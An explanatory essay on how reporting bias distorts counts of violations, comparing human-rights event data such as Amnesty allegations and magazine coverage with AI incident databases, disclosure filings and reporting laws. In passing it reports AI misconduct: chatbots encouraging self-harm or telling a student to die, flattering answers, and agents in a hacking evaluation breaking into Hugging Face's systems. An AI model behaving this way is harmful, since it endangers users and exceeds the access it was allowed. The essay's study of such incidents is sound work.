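# Counting violations: reporting bias in human-rights event data and AI incident databases

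## What does a count of violations measure, and how does it differ from a rate?

Human-rights event data are records of individual abuses, such as killings, disappearances and acts of torture, that researchers and campaigning groups compile from testimony, press reports and official documents. In AI incident databases, which are more recent, editors or software log cases where an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. People use totals from both to compare countries, years, companies and products. A total depends on how many events took place and on how many of them somebody noticed, wrote down and passed on. If the recorded events differ from the unrecorded ones because of how the records were made, researchers call this a selection effect.

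Human-rights researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. It now matters for AI too, because developers publish documents stating how their models should behave, and incident databases are an obvious place to look for signs of how often the models deviate from them.

### How researchers count abuses

An events-based measure counts recorded acts. Landman (2018), in *Democracy and Human Rights*, describes such data as showing what happened, when, and who was involved. An example is the "who did what to whom" model of Patrick Ball, an American social scientist. Ball (2000) recounts in *The Salvadoran Human Rights Commission* that the commission took more than 9,000 interviews between 1979 and 1991 and kept them as written testimonies. A colleague asked Ball to help organize the paper records. According to *El Salvador 1991*, a page by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where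 Ball later worked, he used the model to build a relational database (a set of linked tables) of the violations that witnesses had reported.

A single testimony may describe several victims, acts and armed units, and the model is designed to preserve the links between them. Ball (1996) turned it into a training manual, *Who did what to whom?*, and one section, HRDAG's *Complex violations and shared responsibility*, shows how those links can be lost. In its invented table, the National Guard detains George and Lisa Jones, and the Federal Police then torture and kill them. If the table has one row per victim and a separate column for each force, a reader cannot tell which force killed them, even though the witnesses may have been clear about it. Using one row for each pairing of victim and perpetrator fixes this, but the table then has ten rows for seven victims, and John Smith, whom the two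 forces killed together, has an execution in each of his two rows. Ball's rule is to link each act to its own victim, perpetrator, time and place. Nobody can say how many violations occurred until someone has defined the unit to count, even if every violation was recorded.

To produce a standards-based measure, coders read a year's reports on a country and score its conduct against several defined levels. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1 (full protection) to 5 (full violation). The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) project scores many rights from 0 to 2 and combines some of them into an index from 0 to 8, where higher is better. These scores don't give the number of victims. Unrecorded abuse is still a problem for them, since both projects rely heavily on the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International, as Brook, Clay and Randolph (2020) point out in *Human Rights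 Data for Everyone*.

### Incident databases and model specifications

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID) from submissions, most of them press articles. They log alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, and they do not rule on whether every claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers entries for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) largely by machine. A news service groups articles into events, and language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated matter, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

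In mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The two databases probably draw on much the same press coverage, but their definitions differ slightly and their methods differ a good deal. A sixfold gap between two counts of roughly the same thing is a reason to be careful with either count.

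A model specification is a document in which a developer states how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A specification violation is an output or action that breaks an applicable rule in the specification. An entry in an incident database may or may not describe such a violation.

### Exposure, rate and recording

Three quantities lie behind a recorded count. Exposure, written E, is the number of occasions on which a violation could have occurred. The violation rate, r, is violations divided by exposure. The recording probability, q, is the chance that a violation ends up in the record that somebody is counting. On average, then:

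recorded count = E × r × q

Mengesha and colleagues write that a raw incident count mixes how widely systems are deployed, how often their use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report it.

Suppose a model has ten million conversations in which a certain rule of its specification could apply, and it breaks the rule once in every 10,000. It commits 1,000 violations, and if 2% of them reach the database, the database records 20 incidents. A second model has the same number of these conversations but breaks the rule once in every 100,000. It commits 100 violations, and if 20% of them reach the database, perhaps because reporters are watching its developer closely, the database again records 20. The second model breaks the rule a tenth as often, but the two counts are the same. The second model's count would also be 20 if it had a hundred million of these conversations and 2%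 of its violations were recorded.

Only the first two factors describe events in the world, and only r describes the model's conduct. Dividing the count by exposure helps, but it gives r × q, the rate of *recorded* violations. In both ten-million cases that rate is 2 per million, while the true rates are 100 and 10 per million. The recorded rate can still serve as a lower bound on the true rate if each entry is a real violation and no violation appears twice.

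The identity treats each entry as one violation, but a single AIID entry may cover one death or hundreds of instances of a harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases of chatbots mishandling suicide and self-harm and found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. AIM can instead count one event more than once, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This is the same problem as Ball's with rows and victims, and an analyst has to resolve it before the multiplication means anything. Chance also affects the count. If violations are rare and independent of one another, an expected count of 20 will often come out four or five higher or lower.

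Civil aviation shows how much easier it is to estimate a rate when exposure is known and most events are reported. Fatalities have fallen 81-fold since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles", according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. Passenger miles are the exposure, and airlines know how many they fly. US law also requires the industry to report its accidents and incidents, which should keep q high, according to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*. For AI systems, the same page claims only that the database represents "public incidents", those that gained enough notoriety for the press to cover them.

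### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. An event has to pass all six to be recorded, so the probability that it is recorded is the product of the probabilities of passing each filter in turn.

- **Detection.** The harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it. Much state violence takes place in secret, which Landman, borrowing from the political scientist Will Moore, calls "the fundamental problem of unobservability". A user who believes a chatbot's false answer is in a similar position.
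- **Attribution.** Somebody recognises the harm as a failure of an AI system. A person whose loan application fails may never learn that a model scored it.
- **Recording.** Somebody makes a record, and the record survives. A user who deletes a conversation may destroy the only copy within public reach.
- **Disclosure and reporting.** The record reaches a person who reports it. Human-rights workers know of many abuses that never get this far, Brook and colleagues write, partly because the large organisations hold their published reports to high standards of credibility.
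- **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
- **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a wrong chatbot answer on which nobody relies is usually a product error or an "issue", which AIID keeps apart from incidents.

A model can break a rule of its specification without hurting anyone. The scope filter would exclude such a violation because it falls outside AIID's definition of an incident, even if a newspaper printed the whole conversation.

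Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the filters, so the figures in the table are invented. Each percentage is the share of violations that pass a filter, out of those that passed the previous one. The table starts with 1,000 shocking outputs from a popular chatbot and 1,000 quiet errors, such as slightly worse credit scores for people in certain postcodes.

| Filter | Shocking outputs that pass | Remaining of 1,000 | Quiet errors that pass | Remaining of 1,000 |
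|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 20% | 200 |
| Attribution | 50% | 250 | 25% | 50 |
| Recording | 80% | 200 | 40% | 20 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 25% | 50 | 10% | 2 |
| Capture | 50% | 25 | 50% | 1 |
| Scope | 80% | 20 | 80% | 0.8 |

For the shocking outputs, q is 2%, as in the first worked example. Each filter stops at most three quarters of the shocking outputs that reach it, but together the filters stop 98%. Quiet errors are less likely to get through at only four filters, by a factor of 2 or 2.5 each, but these factors multiply to 25. A thousand shocking outputs therefore leave 20 entries in the database, while a thousand quiet errors leave, on average, less than one. Someone who read the database as a sample of what goes wrong would conclude that AI systems hardly ever make quiet errors.

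A change at a single filter also directly changes the total. If newspapers hire more technology reporters and disclosure of the shocking outputs rises from 25% to 50%, the database gains 40 entries instead of 20, even though the model has not changed.

### When incomplete recording does no damage

Low recording is not in itself fatal to a comparison. If two counts share the same q, it cancels when one divides them:

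(E₁ × r₁ × q) / (E₂ × r₂ × q) = (E₁ × r₁) / (E₂ × r₂)

A database that always caught 2% of violations would understate their number fiftyfold, but if its count doubled, that would still mean, chance aside, that violations had doubled. With exposure figures, one could also compare rates. These comparisons would work without knowing that q was 2%, as long as q stayed constant. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on this property. They prefer trends to absolute numbers because stable biases cancel between two periods if the way of measuring stays fixed.

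The condition is hard to meet. In human-rights work q differs from place to place. Brook and colleagues explain that organisations put their limited money and staff where they expect to achieve most, so their public documentation misses more abuse in some countries than in others. Suppose that security forces kill 1,000 people in a country where monitors travel freely and record half the deaths, and 4,000 in a country that keeps monitors out, where 5% of the deaths are recorded. The counts are 500 and 200, so the country with a quarter of the killings appears to have two and a half times as many. HURIDOCS's *Crunching numbers for human rights*, which introduces a talk with Ball, warns that statistics from such a database may reveal more about the organisation doing the monitoring than about the violence.

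Counts can still be compared when q varies, provided the analyst can defend a limit on how far it varies. If one count is ten times another, and there is good reason to think the recording probabilities differ by a factor of three at most, then the underlying numbers of violations differ by a factor of more than three. For the AI databases, nobody can work out such a limit from the entries alone.

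Attention to AI also changes over time. Dividing a count by the amount of news does not give a violation rate, which needs the amount of AI use as its denominator. The OECD says on the monitor's website that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers simply ran more articles about product launches.

The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the three factors can change together. They estimated how many conversations involved US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. Because no complete data exist, they combined user numbers for ChatGPT, its share of web traffic and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.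 This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's own grading of its models' replies, they then estimated about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm rose about 1.7-fold, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

Matching AIID entries rose from two to twelve over the same period. In the identity, this sixfold rise is the product of a threefold rise in exposure, a rate at 0.56 of its earlier level, and a recording probability about 3.6 times as high, up from just under one in a million to three in a million. These numbers are uncertain because the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the conclusion that exposure grew while harm per conversation did not has only a 58.6% weight in the study's own simulation. Half of the twelve entries also describe safety tests or general patterns rather than one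 person's experience, so the implied recording probability is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

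## Who is in a position to see a violation and report it?

A violation can enter a public record only if somebody willing to report it finds out about it. Human-rights monitors need to get into prisons, speak to detainees and read official files, and governments often stop them. With an AI model, the potential witnesses are the people who can read its conversations, usually the user and the developer.

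### Counting what Amnesty alleged

Torture seldom happens where outsiders can see it. Amnesty International (2017) said it had reported on torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over five years, but warned that it could report only the cases it knew about.

Many social scientists used such reports as if they listed everything a government had done. *Quantitative data in human rights*, published by OpenGlobalRights, calls this the field's "dirty little secret". Its author and the political scientist Courtenay Conrad conceived the Ill-Treatment and Torture (ITT) project in 2007. The ITT coders went through all of Amnesty's public documents from 1995 to 2005 and recorded what Amnesty had alleged, but did not present the total as the number of violations.

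The ITT Project's data include more than 15,000 allegations against governments, according to Conrad, Haglund and Moore (2014), in *Torture allegations as events data*. One file has a row for each allegation, which makes it an events-based measure. Other files on the project's *ITT Data for Download* page have a row for each country and year and give the level of torture that Amnesty alleged. Some of them break that level down by type of victim or by the state agency in control.

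The country-year data also include a yes-or-no marker for restricted access, such as when officials turn a monitor away from a prison. The dataset that Beger and Hill (2019) released for *Examining Repressive and Oppressive State Violence* shows this marker beside the allegation counts. For the United States, the first country in the dataset, Amnesty made more allegations in the years marked as restricted, though one might expect fewer. It made between 107 and 191 allegations a year from 1995 to 1998, when the marker was on, with an average of 144. The average was 69 from 1999 to 2004, when the marker was off.

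US officials may have mistreated fewer people after 1998, or Amnesty may have turned its attention elsewhere. The marker for restricted access also depends on Amnesty's work. The coders had only Amnesty's documents, so they could mark a restriction only if Amnesty had written about one, and Amnesty is most likely to encounter restrictions in countries it is actively investigating. A zero may therefore mean that its researchers gained access or that they never tried to.

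### Modelling the allegations that nobody made

Researchers have also tried to model the torture that allegations leave out. Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, used the ITT data to study how democratic institutions affect torture, separating scarring torture from "clean" torture, which leaves no lasting marks. This distinction also matters for recording, because a burn can back up a victim's testimony. If the police switch to methods that leave no burns, allegations may fall while the number of victims stays the same.

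Their statistical tool is an undercount negative binomial model. A negative binomial distribution describes counts that vary more than independent random events would. The undercount version adds the assumption that some torture goes unreported, and it lets the unreported share differ between countries and years. In outline, a model of this kind multiplies two quantities for each country *i* and year *t*:

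expected allegations = λᵢₜ × qᵢₜ

Here λ is the expected number of violations (exposure times the violation rate), and q is the recording probability. The analyst models λ using factors that might restrain or encourage torturers, such as independent courts, and q using factors that might help or hinder Amnesty, such as access. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the allegations.

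Suppose a country lets monitors into its prisons in some years and keeps them out in others, and the guards behave the same way throughout. Amnesty makes 50 allegations in an open year and 20 in a closed one. The analyst can infer that q in closed years is 40% of its value in open years, but can't tell from the counts how high q is. The counts would be the same if there were a hundred violations a year, with recording probabilities of 50% and 20%, or a thousand, with probabilities of 5% and 2%.

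The analyst has to assume a shape for the relationship to choose between these possibilities. Modellers typically use a curve for q that flattens as it nears 100%, and if the counts flatten in the same way, this gives some information about the level of q. When monitors see only a small fraction of what happens, q stays far below 100% and there is little flattening to detect, so the estimate of the total depends mostly on the assumed curve.

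The assumption that the guards behave the same way in open and closed years may also be wrong. A government that intends to torture more people has a reason to keep monitors out. If violations doubled in the closed years, the same 20 allegations would mean that q had fallen to 20% of its open-year value. An analyst who assumed constant conduct would attribute the whole change to access and miss the rise in torture.

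According to the OpenGlobalRights article, models of this type can estimate the percentage of violations that went unreported, as a range. They also depend on Amnesty making few false allegations. The author thinks this is reasonable because such groups would rather leave out an allegation than correct it later. He concedes that an estimate is not good enough for some purposes, but considers it adequate for testing what makes governments respect rights. That seems right, since a researcher can often test whether courts reduce torture using only relative levels. Finding out how many people the police tortured last year requires the absolute level, which is the weakest part of the model.

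### Why Sweden has a torture record

Although few people associate Sweden with torture, Eck and Fariss (2018) point out in *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden* that Amnesty and the US State Department have both described recurring allegations of ill-treatment and torture by Swedish security forces. They attribute this to the openness of a country's institutions, a factor they say earlier projects to document and measure human rights had not discussed.

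A detainee in an open country can complain to an official body without much fear, and the body writes up the complaint in a file that a monitor can read. A detainee in a closed country may have nobody to complain to, so the open country can collect more allegations even if its police abuse far fewer people. The Swedish allegations may well be accurate, and Sweden's count is probably closer to the truth than a dictatorship's, but comparing the two counts can mislead readers about which country has more abuse.

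An open institution makes it easier for both Amnesty and the State Department to collect allegations, so agreement between them does not rule out reporting bias. The same effect also distorts comparisons of one country over time. A government that sets up a complaints office, or opens its prisons to visitors for the first time, may appear to be getting worse when it is starting to improve.

AI developers face a similar penalty for openness. The earlier estimate of harmful chatbot replies about self-harm relied on figures that OpenAI had published about its own users and models. A rival that published nothing would have given critics less to work with, but the lack of figures would not be evidence that its model behaved better.

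### Who can read the conversation

Users see their own conversations and hardly anyone else's. A user may notice that a chatbot has given a dangerous answer, but can't tell whether this happens once in a hundred conversations or once in a million. The user may also never have heard of the specification that the answer violates. Business customers, such as a bank that runs its help desk on a developer's model, see many more conversations, but confidentiality terms and privacy duties to their own customers often stop them from publishing what they find.

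Developers can generally see the most, because conversations with their hosted models pass through their servers. They may also see signals that no user sees, such as the same failure in thousands of accounts. Journalists, academics and database editors can run their own tests, but otherwise they depend on what developers and users pass on.

Some harms affect people outside the conversation. If an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to carry out a task) breaks into a company's computers, the company sees the damage but not the instructions that led to it. The company may know that an incident occurred but not which model was involved, and the developer's log may be needed to establish whether the agent disobeyed its user or did what the user asked.

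Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain, and looked at how other industries handle the same problem. American aviation collects reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife through one main system and at least ten others. A study they cite estimated that these systems together captured 91% of collisions. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

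Nothing comparable exists for chatbots. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to AIID come from civil society, and that public databases lack industry support. Most of the top contributors therefore cannot see the logs.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

McGregor, who founded AIID, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) why he thinks companies have not filled this gap. When he began the work in 2018, he expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years later, they have not done so on the scale he hoped for.

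McGregor's main explanation is tort law, under which people sue over harm that others have caused them. A claimant must show that harm occurred, and an incident catalogue is a list of harms. In legal discovery, one side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, so a claimant's lawyers could obtain the catalogue. A more candid and detailed account of a failure is more useful both to the company's engineers and to anyone suing the company. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits pending. He also mentions a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and a growing number of product liability cases against OpenAI.

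McGregor has consulted with researchers and governments on six continents, but his account of companies' motives is a personal judgement, and he cites no survey of companies to support it. Fear of bad publicity and concern for users' privacy may matter as much as tort law. Still, his argument fits the records companies apparently keep. Many collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which can serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

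This material probably includes records of specification violations, where a company has them. Many violations harm nobody, so writing them down should carry less legal risk. Some risk would remain, because a file showing that a model often broke a safety rule could help a claimant argue that the developer knew about the danger.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but it would leave the public record as incomplete as before. More generally, Wei and Heim write that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because companies that expect a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. One solution is to run a separate system for each purpose.

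Governments could collect the data, as US agencies already do for aviation accidents and adverse drug reactions. McGregor thinks this is politically hard because a public register of harms would increase the liabilities of powerful companies. He recommends starting with security incidents, where governments have decades of experience and companies have more to gain from sharing. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define a wide range of incident terms and create a path towards federal reporting.

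### What companies tell their investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms that appear in incident databases.

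The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases (AIID, the OECD's AIM and AIAAIC) and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched those of a human coder. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so they could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk at either time.

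For 950 of these incidents, or 50%, no company involved had disclosed the risk type before the incident or did so in its next filing. Allmendinger and colleagues call these incidents "missed", though all 950 were already in a public database and most had presumably been in the news. The term refers to disclosure of the type of risk, so a company could "miss" a well-known incident if it had never warned investors about that kind of harm, and could "cover" an incident without mentioning it.

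They give an example of each from November 2024, both involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already listed that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings listed no matching risk before or after.

Companies had disclosed the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or the concentration of power. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms to investors when somebody can make them pay for those harms. Company size may also matter, because an incident that would alarm a small firm's investors may be too minor for Alphabet to mention. Filings could therefore omit incidents at the companies with the most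 users.

The share of incidents that companies' warnings missed depends partly on how finely the risks are sorted. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. It has also fallen over time, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added more AI risks to their filings. But almost half of the valid matches depend on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the technology, product or harm involved.

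The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The study started from incidents that were already public and could not count those that companies kept to themselves, so this percentage is not an estimate of q. But it does suggest that securities filings add very little to what the press finds. They add even less for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose specifications matter most here. Neither filed with the SEC, so both were outside the sample, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

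### What the law requires developers to report

Laws in the EU, California and New York require some AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. The table lists the main duties, mostly as Mengesha and colleagues describe them.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
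| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

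None of these laws requires the authorities or the companies to publish the individual reports. In the EU, reports under the two articles go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. A chatbot that flatters a user or gives a biased answer may break its specification, but this would normally fall far below the reporting thresholds. Even if every developer obeyed every reporting law, the authorities would see only extreme and untypical examples of what models do wrong.

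The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). Reporting under Article 73 will probably be delayed too, because that article applies to high-risk systems. The duty in Article 55 concerns general-purpose models, a separate category.

Whether other countries have similar laws depends on what counts as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim count China, where a 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government. A government that collects such reports learns about outputs that break its laws, which may not be the ones that harm users or break a developer's specification.

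In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. A count of AI incidents based on official reports would therefore include the breach in the European total but not in California's total of mandatory reports.

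According to GovAI, the public learned about this breach and other recent ones from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that agents had broken into, not from mandatory reports. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trial "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers who report early and candidly. That would address the fear of liability McGregor describes, though regulators would still have to decide how much to publish.

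### Where a full record might exist

Governments and AI developers both have reasons to keep evidence from outsiders, but the evidence differs. The OpenGlobalRights article argues that nobody will ever know how many times in a given year the US government violated the UN Convention against Torture. Guards rarely write down their own crimes, witnesses die, and victims may not know who held them. Some security forces keep files that occasionally become public years later, but these cover only what officials chose to write down, so even full access to every prison would not produce a complete list of what had happened there.

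The developer of a hosted AI model may already have a nearly complete log of conversations. But models whose weights anyone can download can run on other people's computers, which leaves the developer with no log. Developers may also delete conversations after a set period, or agree with business customers not to store them. Mandatory reporting does not necessarily prevent either practice, and GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

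Somebody also has to read the logged conversations, or write software that does, and decide which ones break a rule. Some cases will remain unclear because the log does not show what happened afterwards, for example whether a user acted on bad medical advice. But for many rules, the violation is the text the model wrote, which the log contains. An outside auditor with access to the log could look for violations that no user had noticed or complained about. Human-rights monitors can rarely do this, because most countries have no such record.

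## Which violations do human-rights groups, journalists and database editors pick up?

Monitors and journalists don't have time to write about every abuse they learn of, and the ones they choose are not a random sample. Political scientists have measured these choices for Amnesty International and several leading news publications. There is less evidence on AI incidents, and much of it comes from comparing the contents of different databases.

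### What Amnesty wrote about

Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, asked why Amnesty published more about some countries than others between 1986 and 2000. They took 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases from Amnesty's catalogue and counted how many of each dealt with each country in each year. Background reports are long, require research in the country and go mostly to specialists, while press releases are short and written for journalists and the public. The researchers then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to find what predicted these counts in 148 countries.

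Amnesty wrote more about countries with more severe abuse. The study's results imply that each one-step increase in severity on the five-point Political Terror Scale went with about 25% more background reports and 80% more press releases. Scholars derive one version of this scale from Amnesty's own annual reports, which could make the finding circular, but the version based on US State Department reports gave similar figures. Amnesty also wrote more about countries where armed conflict killed a larger share of the population.

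However, countries with equally bad records did not get equal attention. Among otherwise similar countries, one with an economy ten times as large received about a third more press releases. Amnesty also issued about 11% more press releases for each additional story that news magazines ran on a country's abuses. Neither factor clearly affected background reports. Countries that received more US military aid got more of those, though that result depended on the statistical method. Amnesty also tended to keep writing about the countries it had covered the year before. One manager explained that if Amnesty stopped covering a country, the government might conclude that its behaviour was no longer abusive.

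The United States had the most press releases of any country (136), followed by Israel and the occupied territories (128), and the United Kingdom came seventh with 103. Afghanistan, Somalia and Myanmar had some of the worst scores on the terror scale, but none made the top ten for either type of document. Rwanda was the only one of the ten countries with the deadliest armed conflicts to make either top ten.

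The researchers also interviewed 68 staff of Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. Some said that powerful countries set an example for the rest, so criticising them does more good. Others wanted to show critics in poorer countries that they held the West to the same standard. One manager said that the group raised funds by reporting on high-profile countries and spent some of the money on less visible ones. In the early 1990s, critics inside Amnesty complained about long reports on "countries that no one had ever heard of", and the organisation moved towards more press releases and fewer background reports.

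These are sensible reasons for a campaigning organisation, but they cause problems for anyone who uses its publications as data. The allegation counts of the Ill-Treatment and Torture project, for example, come from Amnesty's documents and so probably reflect the same preferences. It is hard to say how strongly, because Ron and his co-authors counted documents, not the abuses described in them, and a background report may concern one prisoner or thousands.

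### Which abuses made the news magazines

Ramos, Ron and Thoms (2007), in *Shaping the Northern Media's Human Rights Coverage, 1986–2000*, ran a similar analysis on two weeklies, *The Economist* and *Newsweek*. Coders looked for articles that contained the words "human rights" and described a specific abuse in a particular country. They found 1,027 in *The Economist* and 810 in *Newsweek*. Neither magazine reported on such abuses in more than a quarter of the world's countries in any single year.

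Severity again predicted coverage. Across 145 countries, being one step worse on the terror scale went with about 50% more stories. But coverage also rose by about 21% with each doubling of income per head, about 29% with each doubling of population, and about 10% with each extra Amnesty press release. On these estimates, having a little over four times the income per head goes with as much extra coverage as being one step worse on the terror scale.

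Some of this may not be reporting bias. A larger population gives a government more people to abuse, so population may raise the number of violations as well as the chance that a magazine reports each one. Wealth is harder to explain this way, because other studies associate poverty with more repression. The researchers suggest that poor countries lack the roads, telecommunications and news bureaus that help reporters find stories, and that the media take more interest in countries with international influence. Their regression can't separate an abuse that no reporter heard about from one that an editor turned down. The terror scale is coarse, so two countries with the same score may have quite different amounts of abuse.

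It is also unclear whether journalists follow Amnesty or Amnesty follows journalists. Ron and his co-authors used monthly data and found that press releases and media coverage each helped predict the other. Ramos and colleagues used yearly data and found that Amnesty's press releases predicted the next year's coverage, but found no robust effect of coverage on press releases. If either result is right, a press release and a magazine article about the same abuse are not independent discoveries.

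### Guatemala and Ethiopia

In *The Latin Bias*, Hafner-Burton and Ron asked whether the region where an abuse took place also affected its coverage. They extended the magazine data back to 1981, covered 142 countries, and accounted for severity, wealth, population, Amnesty's press releases and several other factors.

*The Economist* would be expected to run 47% fewer human-rights stories about a country in Asia than about a comparable one in Latin America, and *Newsweek* 59% fewer. For countries in the Middle East and North Africa, the expected shortfalls were 50% and 83%, respectively.

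The paper's main example compares Guatemala with Ethiopia. Government forces killed close to 200,000 people in Guatemala during the 1970s and 1980s, and Ethiopia's "Red Terror" and the repression that followed were, by the paper's account, similarly bloody. Between 1981 and 2000, the two magazines together published 54 stories on human-rights abuses in Guatemala and four on abuses in Ethiopia. Coverage of Ethiopia stayed low even after a new government appointed a special prosecutor to investigate the former dictator, Mengistu Haile Mariam, and hundreds of his colleagues.

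The statistical evidence is weaker than this example. Ethiopia is in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the gap between that region and Latin America was not statistically significant in the main models for the two weeklies. The estimate for Africa was lower than for Latin America in all 88 additional checks, but the difference was significant in only 42% of them. Separate data on the *New York Times* did show a significant gap. Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two countries, because the Red Terror took place mostly in the late 1970s, before the article count begins.

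Journalists' choice of words may also affect the results. An article that described killings in Ethiopia as part of a civil war, without using the words "human rights", would not appear in the data. The study therefore measures coverage of abuses only when journalists described them in human-rights terms.

To find out why Latin America received so much attention, Hafner-Burton and Ron emailed 24 experienced journalists, and 13 replied. Several pointed to US foreign policy. In the 1980s, Congress was arguing about aid to Central American governments, so a massacre there was also relevant to US politics. Hafner-Burton and Ron tested the journalists' suggestions and found that closeness to the United States, relevance to its policy and a magazine's earlier coverage explained some of the preference, but much of it remained unexplained.

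The preference also seems to be specific to human rights, since Latin America usually gets a middling or small share of American foreign news as a whole. An analyst therefore can't measure press bias on one subject and use the result to correct the figures for another. The same probably applies within AI, where newspapers may cover a car crash quite differently from a chatbot's bad advice.

### How entries reach the AI databases

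Anyone can submit a report to AIID's editors through a public web form. When Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. AIID does not define harm strictly and advises contributors to submit a case if they can plausibly argue that harm occurred, which leaves editors considerable discretion.

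Most submitters have sent in only one report, but a handful have sent in hundreds, and the most active are current or former AIID editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people read and search for. If they follow deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) more closely than errors in medical software, deepfakes will probably make up more of the database even if the medical errors are more common.

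AIM gathers its entries largely by machine, so it relies much less on individual editors. Ledford (2025) reports in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that in 2024 AIM's news came from Event Registry, a commercial service, and its software took each incident's headline and summary from the article whose source ranked highest for web traffic. This method keeps the personal interests of a small editorial team from shaping the entries, but it means that most users see a popular site's version of events first.

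Both databases mostly reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. An AIID editor can look for neglected stories, and Event Registry can scan far more articles than any editor could, but neither is much help in finding a failure that no reporter wrote about.

### Which AI failures become news

Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse and systemic ones. A fatal car crash gives a reporter a date, a place and a victim to write about. When a hiring model scores some applicants slightly too low, there is no single event to report. The model may harm thousands of people, but each of them sees only one rejection, and rejections are common.

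Reporters can check problems with consumer products more easily than those with business software, because they can open a chatbot and repeat a reader's experience in a few minutes. They can't examine a system inside a bank or an insurance company unless an employee leaks something or a court case makes documents public.

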